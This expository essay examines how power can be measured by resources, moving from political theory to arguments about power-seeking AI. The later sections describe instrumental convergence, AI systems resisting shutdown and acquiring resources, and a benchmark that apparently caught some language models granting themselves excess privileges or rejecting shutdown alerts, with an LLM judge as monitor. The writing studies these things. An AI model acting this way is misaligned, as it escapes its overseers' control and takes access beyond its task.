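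*Deficiency of Disparity*, an article on military power and theories of great-power rivalry, helps to explain why such forecasts go wrong. It argues that comparisons of CINC scores or GDP assume that a state mobilises its whole economy for war, and leave out its readiness and its ability to project force. Russia attacked with fewer than 200,000 troops and did not call up reservists on a large scale until September. Ukraine ordered a general mobilisation at once, and foreign governments sent it weapons that its own totals don't include. Russia therefore failed at Kyiv mostly because of skill and circumstances. It had the right kind of resource, unlike the United States in Vietnam, because tanks and infantry are suited to capturing a city.

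Totals of population and industry became more relevant as the war in Ukraine went on, since a long war gives both sides time to train workers as soldiers and use their factories to make shells. Even then, the relevant total for Ukraine included whatever its allies chose to send.

Kitchen recommends that analysts use war games and similar simulations to examine how an advantage on paper would work against a particular opponent. This makes them estimate skill and circumstances in advance, as Baldwin wanted. But a war game about Kyiv in January 2022 would have needed sound estimates of Russian logistics and Ukrainian resolve, which most outside observers misjudged.

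## Can power be measured by resources after all?

The standard index of national capability predicts disputes badly, but a score built from the same figures does much better. So one can reject the usual ways of counting resources and still hold that a better count would measure power. Keith Dowding has defended this view since the 1990s. In *Power, Capability and Ableness: The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy*, he argues that measuring power by resources is no fallacy if one measures them relationally. John Mearsheimer, who studies war, and Walter Korpi, who studied class conflict, defended counting resources for other reasons.

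### The alcohol in the whisky

Discussing the whisky example in the same article, Dowding argues that the alcohol gives whisky its power to intoxicate. The same glass affects different drinkers differently, which may seem to show that the alcohol isn't the whisky's power, but Dowding replies that the drinker's other features only determine how strong the effect is. A chemist who has found the alcohol can predict that gin will also make people drunk and that alcohol-free whisky won't.

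Dowding thinks that social scientists want to find the properties that explain who gets what, and that the meaning of the word "power" is a separate matter. He told Zan Boag, in an interview for the magazine *New Philosopher*, that he has no definition of his own. Scientists examined certain phenomena first, he said, and defined energy afterwards. He does think an agent can have power without using it, which is why he looks at resources. An agent wins no contests with a power it never uses, so anyone who wants to detect that power has to look at what the agent could use.

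Dowding treats varying conditions the same way. People call a glass fragile because it breaks easily at the temperatures at which they handle it, and a scientist would define its fragility relative to temperature. Philosophers have imagined a god who stops fragile things from breaking. If the god intervenes only sometimes, Dowding says in a note to *Power, Capability and Ableness*, we should find out when, or treat the interventions as random with some probability. Once we have stated the conditions, we can tell from the glass's underlying structure what it will do.

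Whisky is a favourable case, however, because more alcohol never makes a drinker more sober, whereas social resources can backfire. A large bribe may win over one official but prompt another to call the police, so we learn little from counting the briber's cash until we know which official is on duty. Dowding answers this by including such facts in the measurement.

### The same money at different auctions

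Dowding says that money's power is relative to its distribution. Suppose a house goes to the highest bidder at an open auction, and everybody present would spend all they have to get it. The table shows how a woman would fare in five such auctions.

| Auction | Her money | Rivals' money | Her share of all the money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2m | $1.5m and $1m | 44% | She wins |
| 2 | $2m | $2.5m and $1m | 36% | She loses |
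| 3 | $1m | $0.75m and $0.5m | 44% | She wins |
| 4 | $2m | $2.1m | 49% | She loses |
| 5 | $2m | five rivals with $1.5m each | 21% | She wins |

A bidder wins a house at auction. In a second auction for it, she loses with the same sum because one rival has become richer, and in a third she wins with half as much. So we can't tell whether she is able to buy the house from her bank statement alone, but we can if we have the bank statements of everyone in the room.

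The last two auctions show that a measure can be relational and still be the wrong one. Her share of all the money doesn't determine whether she wins, since she loses with 49% and wins with 21%. To win under these rules, she only needs more money than her richest rival. If the seller instead raffled the house at a dollar a ticket and everyone spent everything, her share would equal her chance of winning. An analyst therefore has to know the rules before choosing a measure.

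Other people's plans matter as well. In the first auction, the two rivals could pool their money and outbid her with $2.5 million, although nobody's holdings would have changed. In an auction with sealed bids, she might offer $1.4 million in the hope of a bargain and lose to the rival who offers $1.5 million. Dowding accepts that strategic considerations like these belong to the concept of power. He mentions studies of American state supreme courts, where each judge has one vote but voting early apparently helps too. Decisions went with the first judges to vote more often when the judges voted in order of seniority than when they voted in reverse or random order.

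Dowding defines an agent's power so that it doesn't depend on what other people happen to want. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote a definition from his earlier work, on which power is the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the situations that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. Dowding calls the effect of their actual preferences luck.

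We can apply this definition to the auction if we assume that each rival is as likely as not to want the house and that rivals bid separately. Rivals with less money than the woman can't stop her. With one richer rival she gets the house half the time, with two a quarter of the time, and with three an eighth:

P = (½)ᵏ

where k is the number of people in the room who have more money than she does. If she inherits enough to overtake one of three richer rivals, her power doubles from 1/8 to 1/4. If everyone's fortune doubles, it stays the same.

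This result supports the defence. The calculation uses only holdings and rules, much as the voting indices do. Among equally skilled bidders, the richer one never has less power than the poorer one, so the ranking claim is true in this setting. We can also infer from her resources that she has a certain chance of getting the house, but to infer that she can get it this afternoon, we would need to know whether the richer people want it.

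Using resources to measure power doesn't support the claim that power and resources are the same thing. The woman has $2 million in both of the first two auctions, but she can buy the house only in the first, so her power to buy it isn't the money.

### Sen and Dworkin

Dowding used this argument to reinterpret Sen's proposal that a theory of justice should compare people's capabilities rather than their incomes. He holds that Sen's capabilities are reducible to individual power, so that the capability to get across town is just the power to do so. If a relational measure of resources can capture people's powers, it can also capture their capabilities, and Sen's proposal is much closer to a theory that equalises resources than it looks.

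Dowding had in mind the theory of the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide up everything on a desert island by auction, using equal numbers of clamshells as money. They repeat the auction until nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. The price of a field or a milking cow depends on how much the others would give for it, so Dworkin measured resources relationally from the start.

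Dworkin also counted people's health and physical and mental capacities as resources, although they can't be auctioned. To decide how much a disabled person should receive, he asked how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability. On his view, two people with equal incomes have unequal resources if one of them can't walk. Sen's example of the disabled person is a good objection to a theory based only on income, but Dworkin's theory already accounts for it. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Dworkin argued that Sen's view was the same as his own unless it amounted to equalising people's happiness.

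Sen and Dworkin still differ. LibreTexts' *The role of resources in the capability approach* explains that resources matter in that approach as instruments, while the ultimate concern is what people can do and be. If a railway station has no lift, a government following Dworkin's insurance scheme would give a wheelchair user money, whereas one that starts from her ability to catch a train would install a lift. Dowding says that his own notion of resources is broader than Dworkin's, and a broad enough notion could include the layout of stations. But then the claim that Sen is close to Dworkin depends on how broadly "resources" is defined.

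LibreTexts' *What about power and political economy?* reports a more practical complaint from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. He thinks that Sen's followers distract from huge inequalities in income and wealth by focusing on people's differing abilities to convert resources. When one person has a thousand times as much money as another, differences in metabolism or mobility are unlikely to change who can do more. Conversion matters more when people have similar resources, and simply counting resources may be good enough for the largest gaps.

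### Mearsheimer on defining power by outcomes

Dowding adjusts the count of resources until it fits what agents can do. The American scholar John Mearsheimer takes almost the opposite approach in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He defines a state's power as its material capabilities, chiefly its armed forces and the wealth and population it can use to build them up. He accepts that the state with more power in this sense won't always win.

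Mearsheimer rejects the view that a state's power is its control over outcomes, so that whoever wins a war was the more powerful side. On that view, he argues, nobody could assess the balance of power until the fighting was over. Russia would also have been more powerful than France in 1812 because Napoleon's invasion failed, although by his count the French had more than twice as many front-line soldiers. Finally, scholars want to know how power, as a means, affects who wins. If power is just winning, then "France lost because Russia was more powerful" means only that France lost because Russia won.

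These are good objections to defining power by results, but a third option is to treat power as an ability. In June 1812 the French army was able to reach Moscow, which it did in September, but it was probably unable to make the Tsar accept terms. Both were already facts about the army and its enemy in June, even if few people could have established the second at the time. Someone who treats power as an ability doesn't have to say that Russia was more powerful overall, or wait until the war ends to judge what either side had the power to do.

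Mearsheimer still has a point about explanation. "The French lost because they were unable to win" is about as informative as saying, like Molière's doctor, that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". A useful explanation would mention the length of the supply line, the Russian decision to retreat, the shortage of fodder and the spread of typhus. Some of these facts concern resources, and a historian has to describe all of them without presupposing who won.

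The definition makes the ranking claim true, but only because "more powerful" now means "having more material capability". It doesn't show that a higher-ranked state can make a lower-ranked one do what it wants. That would need evidence about the particular dispute. Mearsheimer himself says that the balance of power is not a highly reliable predictor of military success, since strategy, intelligence, resolve, weather or disease can give the weaker side a decisive advantage.

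### Korpi on unions and strikes

The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi wanted to know how power was distributed between employers and workers. In *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983) and other work, he recommended studying power resources, which he defined as the attributes that enable actors to reward or punish one another. Employers have capital, while workers have their labour, which gives each worker little influence alone but much more when they combine in unions and parties. Korpi compared countries using figures such as the share of employees in unions and the left's share of votes and cabinet seats.

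He had a good reason not to count victories. Using power uses up resources, and a much weaker side seldom starts a fight, just as weak states often give way before a dispute begins. A researcher who studies only open conflicts will therefore find few cases where power is most unequal.

Sweden was one of the most strike-prone countries in the world until the early 1930s. The Social Democrats took office in 1932, and within a couple of decades strikes had become rare. Korpi argued that strikes declined because workers had gained another kind of power. With their party in government, they could pursue higher living standards through taxes and social insurance, which required less sacrifice from them than strikes did. On this account, someone who measured workers' power by their strikes would mistakenly conclude that they had lost most of it.

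Korpi's approach supports modest inferences from resources to power. It predicts tendencies, such as more generous welfare states where labour is well organised. It also supports a rough ranking among countries with similar institutions, but the ranking becomes unreliable when institutions differ. In France, for example, only about a tenth of employees belong to a union, yet collective agreements cover nearly all of them because the government extends the agreements to firms that didn't sign. A count of members would greatly understate what French unions can obtain.

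American unions face the reverse problem. Lukes and Haglund point out that American law protects workers only weakly against being fired for organising, and companies can prolong a conflict until the workers' resources run out. How much power a union gains from an extra thousand members therefore depends on labour law and the employer's reserves. Korpi could include both in a fuller list of resources, as Dowding would.

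### What may count as a resource?

Critics could object that a defender who lengthens the list in this way has conceded their point. Dowding's measure now includes an agent's holdings, everyone else's holdings, the rules, the order of play and, in the case of capabilities, the agent's body. Those who complained of a vehicle fallacy objected to looking only at the first of these. *The journey of power in international theory*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, states the usual critical view: "Power is not in resources, but in the relation of actors." Dowding can accept much of this, since he thinks the value of a resource lies partly in its relation to what others have.

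He can still claim that, in the auction, we could work out each bidder's power in advance without knowing what anyone wanted. A critic who thinks that power can't be separated from what the other party wants must deny that the resulting number measures power at all. But if "resource" came to mean anything that helps an agent succeed, no failure could count against the defence, which is the complaint Guzzini made about Baldwin's account.

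So a good deal depends on what goes on the list. Dowding gave Boag five items, four of them from the game theorist John Harsanyi: information, authority, conditional incentives such as threats and offers, and unconditional incentives such as a tax on salt. Dowding added reputation, with the example of a schoolboy who is too weak to beat a bully but never gives way, so that the bully eventually leaves him alone.

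Reputation is hard to measure. The boy's reputation is what others expect him to do when they push him, and a general's may be their expectation that he will win. To measure it, a researcher would have to ask people who they think would prevail, and their answers are already judgments about power. Hobbes wrote that "reputation of power is power", which is true enough, but a scale that includes reputation partly measures power by opinions about power. Money and votes have less of this problem.

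Deciding what to leave out is equally hard. After the Second World War, farmers made up around 2% of British voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, but governments of both parties often did what they wanted. Dowding's explanation is that farming was strategically important, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers. He calls such people systematically lucky, because their place in society regularly gets them what they want without their having to act. *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003), his reply to the political theorist Brian Barry, defends both this idea and the resource account of power. The resource account depends on the idea of systematic luck, because if the farmers' success were evidence of great power, a count of their resources would have missed it.

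Dowding also described capitalists as systematically lucky, because politicians who want to be re-elected look after business without being asked. Lukes and Haglund think the idea of systematic luck hides power that ought to be visible. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their ordinary business, since a government's chances at the next election depend on whether firms invest. They add that chance alone can't plausibly explain a lasting match between a group's interests and what happens. Dowding answers in the interview that he doesn't use "luck" to mean only chance. He thinks the distinction between luck and power matters because stopping people from using their power requires different measures from changing a system that favours them when they do nothing.

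Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, presses the objection with the case of a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. He does nothing and gets what he wants, but it would be strange to call him merely lucky. Abizadeh tests whether someone has the power to obtain an outcome by asking whether it would come about if that person favoured it.

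The test separates the two cases quite well. If the godfather changed his mind about who should run the docks, his men would change their plans. If British farmers had decided in 1950 that the country should grow less food, a government worried about shortages would probably have ignored them. So it seems right to call the godfather powerful and the farmers lucky, at least on that issue. Capitalists are harder to place, since a government that wants investment will follow some changes in their wishes and resist others. Dowding could count the henchmen's loyalty among the godfather's resources, but he would be doing so because we had already judged the godfather powerful.

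The Italian political scientist Pamela Pansardi makes this point in general terms in *Why We Do Need a Concept of Power* (2021). She says that Dowding reduces power to power resources, and argues that we need a concept of power to know what counts as a resource for it. Wealth and left-handedness are both personal attributes, but we list only wealth as a political resource because we already have some idea of what political resources are supposed to enable people to do.

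In *Power: ambiguous not vague*, published the same year, Dowding says he thinks that one simple sense of "power" underlies all the accounts, and that their proponents really disagree about which cases the word should cover. He recommends adding subscripts where a term has several uses. A critic can then call her own notion power₁ and leave his analysis standing as an account of power in his sense.

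In his 2021 reply to Pansardi and other commentators, Dowding adds that things can be measured without a precise definition. He says that physicists have no precise definition of force or temperature but measure both extensively, and that engineers design devices that depend on convective heat transfer even though it is difficult to measure exactly.

The history of the thermometer suggests that Dowding and Pansardi are each partly right. People built useful thermometers long before they had a theory of heat, so Dowding is right that measurement can come before definition. But they chose liquids that rose in the tube when things felt hotter, and without that rough idea of hot and cold they would have had no reason to choose one instrument over another. Pansardi's argument shows that we need at least a rough concept of power, but not that we need a full definition before we start counting resources.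 Dowding accepts the need for a rough concept when he says that all accounts of power share a simple sense. Using subscripts to separate two notions of power doesn't settle the godfather's case, because a reader who wants to know who runs the docks still has to decide which notion answers that question.

In a note to the same reply, Dowding writes that the power agents hold "is identified by their resources". If he means that we can measure people's power by examining their resources, Kenny could agree, since a thermometer can measure heat without being heat. If he means that the power is the resources, they can't be just the woman's $2 million, because that stayed the same when she lost the power to buy the house. They would have to include her rivals' money and the auctioneer's rules, and she doesn't possess either.

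## What do arguments about power-seeking AI mean by power?

Dowding explicitly measures power by resources. Writers who worry that AI systems will seek power are often less clear about what they mean by the word. Some use it to mean useful things such as money and computing equipment, and others use it to mean an ability to bring things about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that few versions of the argument discuss the notion of power at any length.

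The argument distinguishes what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. An AI system that makes and carries out plans might have almost any final goal, such as curing a disease or, in a stock example, making as many paperclips as possible. Whatever its goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, and it will usually do better with more money, energy and computing equipment. Systems with very different goals would therefore have reasons to seek the same means, a claim philosophers call "instrumental convergence", and a capable planner would recognise those reasons. Some of these systems may then try to gain and keep power at people's expense, unless people can reliably give them goals that rule this out.

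### Power as useful things

The early statements of this argument were about resources and hardly mentioned power. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) described tendencies he expected in almost any advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted them, including "drives toward the acquisition of resources". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that systems would be motivated to get other people's resources by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder, and would also look for new ways to use existing resources, such as fusion energy.

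Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with most of their aims. He looked for means that "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, such as resources and survival. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a possible exception, an AI system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

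None of this depends on a view about what power is. If money helps with both making paperclips and curing diseases, a system with either goal has a reason to get money, whether or not we call money power.

Carlsmith (2021) made power central to the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In a footnote, he defines it roughly as "the type of thing" that helps many different agents achieve many different aims "in a given environment". Taken literally, this definition makes money itself a form of power, so it covers what Kenny would call vehicles. It also covers things that aren't possessions, such as an agent's survival and its skill at planning, because they help with most objectives too.

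The words "in a given environment" are important because what helps an agent in one environment may be useless in another. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding the other team, but both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps. Blocks helped in that game, but they would be useless to an agent trading shares, much as oil didn't help governments before anyone had a use for it.

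Elsewhere in the same report, Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". Having options is much closer to an ability than to a possession. He also says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". That is true on his definition, because anything that didn't help with many objectives wouldn't count as power. But it takes evidence to establish which things do help. Carlsmith's candidates include money, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence.

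Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts Carlsmith's definition and says that acquiring money, for example, is one way to acquire power. But he later says that the same definition is clearly about what an agent can achieve. He calls this "power-to" and contrasts it with power over other people, a distinction he needs to separate several forms of human disempowerment. By then he is treating resources as a means to power-to.

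These two readings can differ on how much power someone has. Suppose a castaway on an uninhabited island has a suitcase full of banknotes. Money is the type of thing that generally helps people pursue their objectives, so on the first reading he has plenty of power. On the second he has hardly any, because he can't use the notes for anything except fuel. Carlsmith's full definition avoids the problem if the environment is the island, but Bales leaves out the reference to an environment when he quotes the definition.

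### Power as an ability

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their model, an agent moves between states of its surroundings, and how much each state is worth to it depends on its goals. The power a state confers is how well the agent could do from that state onwards if it pursued its goal perfectly, averaged over the goals it might have. Thorstad summarizes their notion of power as "the ability of agents to achieve a range of goals".

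Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down permanently or walk into a hall with two rooms, where it can stay in either room forever. Let shutdown and each room have a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. On average, shutdown is worth 1/2 and the better of the two rooms is worth 2/3. An agent in the hall therefore has more power than one that has let people shut it down, even though the agent in the hall owns nothing.

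Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to confer more power in this sense. They only conjectured, extrapolating from their results, that agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also treats power as an ability, "the ability to influence outcomes in the world". More precisely, it is the ability to influence how probable those outcomes are. For example, a newspaper that can't decide an election may still be able to raise a candidate's chances from 40% to 45%. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a chance, with the chances adding up to 100%. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of these distributions.

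Tarsney offers several ways to make "wider range" precise. To see how the two simplest work, imagine that a city is going to build a museum in the north, the east or the west, and that an AI agent may have some influence over the choice:

| Position | What the agent can do | Chances it can bring about (north, east, west) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Only 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | Promote the northern site | Anything between 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
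| 3 | Promote any site | Up to 2/3 for whichever site it likes, with 1/6 for each of the others, and any mixture of these |

The agent has more power by inclusion in position 2 than in position 1, because it can still do nothing, which leaves the chances as they are in position 1, but it can also do something else.

Position 3 gives the agent more power than position 1 by interiority, a more demanding relation than inclusion. The positions can be drawn in a triangle where each corner stands for the certainty of one site and each point is a way of dividing the chances among the sites. Position 1 is the point at the centre, and position 2 is a line from the centre towards the northern corner. Position 3 is a smaller triangle with the centre well inside it, so the agent can move the chances some way in every direction. Position 3 also gives more power than position 2, but only by inclusion,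 because the line reaches a corner of the smaller triangle.

The two relations lead to different predictions about agents whose goals nobody knows. Tarsney assumes that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value for it. Between positions 1 and 2, it will choose position 2 if it likes the northern site better than the average of the other two. Otherwise it has no use for the extra influence and is indifferent. If its liking for each site is a random number between 0 and 1, and it tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it will choose position 2 three times out of four. Between positions 1 and 3, it will always choose position 3, unless it doesn't care where the museum goes. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get position 3.

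With some idealisation, Tarsney can treat survival and information as cases of inclusion. An agent that survives usually still has the option of doing nothing, and one that learns something without giving anything up can still act as it would have in ignorance. Resources are harder to treat this way. He suggests that more money, energy or compute might increase an agent's power by interiority, since these help with whatever goals it has. But he admits that this assumption "involves quite a bit of idealization".

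In the museum example, money expands the agent's range in every direction only if the agent can spend it effectively on all three sites. Suppose the council is so suspicious of rich outsiders that it rejects the eastern site as soon as the agent becomes wealthy. The agent can now do more for the north and the west but nothing for the east. Neither the old range nor the new one contains the other, so we can't say by inclusion or interiority whether the agent has gained or lost power, although it is richer.

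Many positions can't be ranked for a deeper reason. Suppose one agent can veto any one of three sites, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each, and another agent can raise any site's chance to 60%, leaving the other two with 20% each. An agent that would be content with either of two sites should prefer the veto, because it guarantees one of them, while raising one site's chance gives only an 80% chance of getting either. An agent that wants one particular site should prefer to raise its chance, since 60% is better than 50%. Tarsney adapts this kind of case to prove that no ranking of all positions by power can reliably show which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Lukes's two ministers raised a similar difficulty, because how much power each had overall depended on how much each issue mattered.

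The difficulty disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other option would serve its goals better, whatever they were. Tarsney thinks his results are therefore most informative about AI systems with a good chance of getting something close to absolute power, and may be of little use for understanding systems in a world where many agents limit one another's power.

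Even absolute power need not come from having many resources. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them proposed other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the toppings, which depends on how the others would react, not on who has the most money.

An ability-based definition can make instrumental convergence too easy to establish. Tarsney quotes a warning about this from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to examine the thesis. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then power is obviously useful, and saying so is uninformative. Tarsney replies that his results aren't trivial, since they also show that agents would make some sacrifices and take some risks to gain more power.

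That is a fair reply, but Gallow's warning also applies to definitions in terms of useful things. If power is whatever helps with most goals, we still have to find out what helps. To predict that a system will try to take over a data centre, for example, we need evidence that doing so would help it more than the alternatives.

### Two travellers and a taxi

Levinstein and Rushing (2023) think the argument conflates three notions of power, which they discuss under the heading "A Pun on Power" in *Robustness and Resource Control*.

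They call one of them resource control power, "the ability to allocate, withhold, and generally control valuable resources". The president of the United States has more of it than anyone else. Resources here include other people's labour and decisions, but only what matters to humanity counts, so controlling all the iron on earth would qualify but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not. This notion matters most for the fear that AI systems will take over, because people need those resources too.

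Resource control power is defined in terms of resources, but it is still an ability. An official who decides who gets the iron in a warehouse has this power, but the warehouse itself does not. Levinstein and Rushing add that someone who could become king of the world but chose not to would be powerful in this sense, though less so than an actual king, who can direct resources more easily.

Goal robust power is being in a position to achieve a fixed goal even if circumstances change. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that traveller can still catch the plane, and has this advantage even if the bus arrives on time. Levinstein and Rushing say that the money isn't intrinsically power here, because what matters is that the traveller can change plans.

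What gives an agent this kind of power depends on its goal and skills. A car makes it much easier to get to work on time, but only for someone who can drive. Money is useful for many goals, but not especially for becoming a Catholic monk. A chess player who controls the centre of the board is better placed to respond to unforeseen moves, but the value of a position depends partly on how well the player can use it.

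When observers don't know what an agent wants, they can ask how likely it is to succeed across the goals it might have. Levinstein and Rushing call this goal agnostic power, and cite Turner and colleagues in describing it. An agent's goal agnostic power depends on what the observer believes. If an observer learns that a system cares only about proving theorems, its goal agnostic power may change for that observer, although the system can do exactly what it could before. This makes the notion useful for forecasting but rather odd as an account of what the system can do.

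What counts as power under one of the three notions often doesn't count under another. A president can influence carbon emissions and always has enough to eat, but can't easily play professional baseball or avoid the press. The office therefore brings a great deal of resource control power but is useful for only some goals. A great mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, since money pays for food and shelter, but might not give up years of mathematics to become rich.

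Levinstein and Rushing apply the same reasoning to an AI system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It needs computers, so it might try to seize chip factories, or it might decide that the safest way to have good computers for a very long time is to keep a healthy economy that produces and improves them. They conclude that an AI system with a distant goal would predictably seek goal robust power, but whether it would try to control the resources people depend on is much less clear.

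### Measuring what a system takes

Researchers who test AI systems can't average over every goal a system might have, so they need something easier to observe. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, define power-seeking as trying to gain resources, escape oversight or avoid being shut down "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks".

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) instead describes power-seeking as actions that increase an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of objectives by preserving options, acquiring resources and keeping control of its environment. A system that fills a disk with files it will never be able to use is seeking power under the definition in *SysAdmin*, but not under this description, because filling the disk hasn't increased its ability to do anything.

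In the benchmark, a language model plays a system administrator in a sealed-off Linux environment. It receives ten tasks one after another, with up to 25 turns for each. On every turn it writes a command and explains its thinking, and it can see the results of automatic tests. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that a model could finish without extra access, but where such access might be an advantage. For instance, a model asked to create a user who can only read log files might do so and also give itself unlimited administrative rights.

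Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acts as the judge. It reads the commands and the reasoning and flags five kinds of action that go beyond the task: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and strategic concealment. A model may take wider permissions without penalty if the task requires them.

Azarm and colleagues ran the tasks under four conditions. In the first, they told the model they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In the second, they told it they would review its approach for shortcuts. The third combined both messages, and the fourth had neither. They tested seven models, most of which were no longer their developers' best, ten times in each condition, for a total of 2,800 completed tasks.

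The judge flagged 51 of these, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with it about 40 of them, or 1.4%. After correction, the rates were:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Before correction, modification of the environment was the most common category, at 2.38% on average, followed by resource acquisition at 0.87%. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% with neither a threat nor a warning.

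Azarm and colleagues also tested whether the judge could recognise power-seeking by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to acquire extra privileges and to persist when someone tried to stop it. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can catch blatant cases but not how often it misses subtle ones. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had labelled harmless, found no mistakes, and assumed the rest were harmless too.

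Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, the highest in the table, probably exaggerates its tendency to seek power. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and it often started the next one without instructions, guessing from the name what to do. Azarm and colleagues regard some of this behaviour as hallucination, not as an attempt to gain anything.

A low score can be misleading too. Grok 4 Fast has a perfect record, but it tended to give up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and never completed more than 43% of its tasks in any condition. Across all the models, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer. A model may therefore score well because it solves problems quickly or because it stops trying. Azarm and colleagues ignore task completion when they score power-seeking, but it still affects the result indirectly.

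The scores also depend on what the researchers chose to include. Partway through some runs, they sent the model a security alert with a valid code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts on the grounds that somebody was trying to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs. Azarm and colleagues list resistance to shutdown or oversight as a sign of power-seeking, but they scored these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. If they had counted the refusals as power-seeking, they could hardly have described power-seeking as minimal in these two models. There is a case for leaving the refusals out, since a careful human administrator might also distrust a sudden order to stop work.

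Someone also has to decide how much access a task needs. The first versions of the judge flagged too much, so Azarm and colleagues rewrote its instructions. The final version ignores unnecessary use of administrator rights where this is standard practice. A stricter judge would have produced higher scores from the same commands.

The benchmark measures what a model tends to do (its propensity), which Azarm and colleagues distinguish from its capabilities. A model's score is therefore a poor guide to how much power it has. If an administrator gives a model complete control of a company's servers and the model never takes anything more, it scores zero, although it could delete every file on them. A model can also become more powerful without exceeding its task, for example by coming across a password in a file it has to read.

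A model that gives itself permissions it doesn't need won't necessarily be able to do more. Permission to change a disconnected printer's settings adds almost nothing to what it can do, while permission to switch off the monitoring software might add a great deal. The judge could flag either as excessive. To find out how much power a model had gained, researchers would have to compare what it could do with and without the extra permissions.

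## How well do computing power and money measure what an AI can do?

It takes many tests to find out what an AI model can do, and nobody can run them before the model exists. The European Union and California therefore count the arithmetic operations used to train it. Analysts also compare AI developers and countries by their chips, and in some experiments researchers give several models the same sum of money and see which ends up richest. The training count is a fairly good guide to which models are strongest at a given date, but a much worse one for comparing models from different years. An agent's starting money is almost no guide to how well it will do.

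### Counting operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, and the computer adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. This gives a standard approximation:

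training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in this calculation.

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time also gives the total. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of full speed for 30 days would do about 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates by a research organisation that tracks the industry, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it worked on a single model at the same 40%, it would do 10²⁵ operations in under five hours.

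The link between training operations and ability is well established. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that more compute lets developers train larger models on more data, and that these models perform better across various tasks. But a model doesn't have its training compute available in the way a buyer has her money, because the developer used it up before anyone used the model. Training compute is more like a graduate's school fees, which are some evidence of what she learned but which she can't spend again. In Kenny's terms, the number of training operations is a symptom of the model's ability, and the vehicle is the trained parameters together with the chips that run them.

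### Thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. So the law defines the class by capability and treats compute as evidence of it.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider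 can ask for a review of such a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

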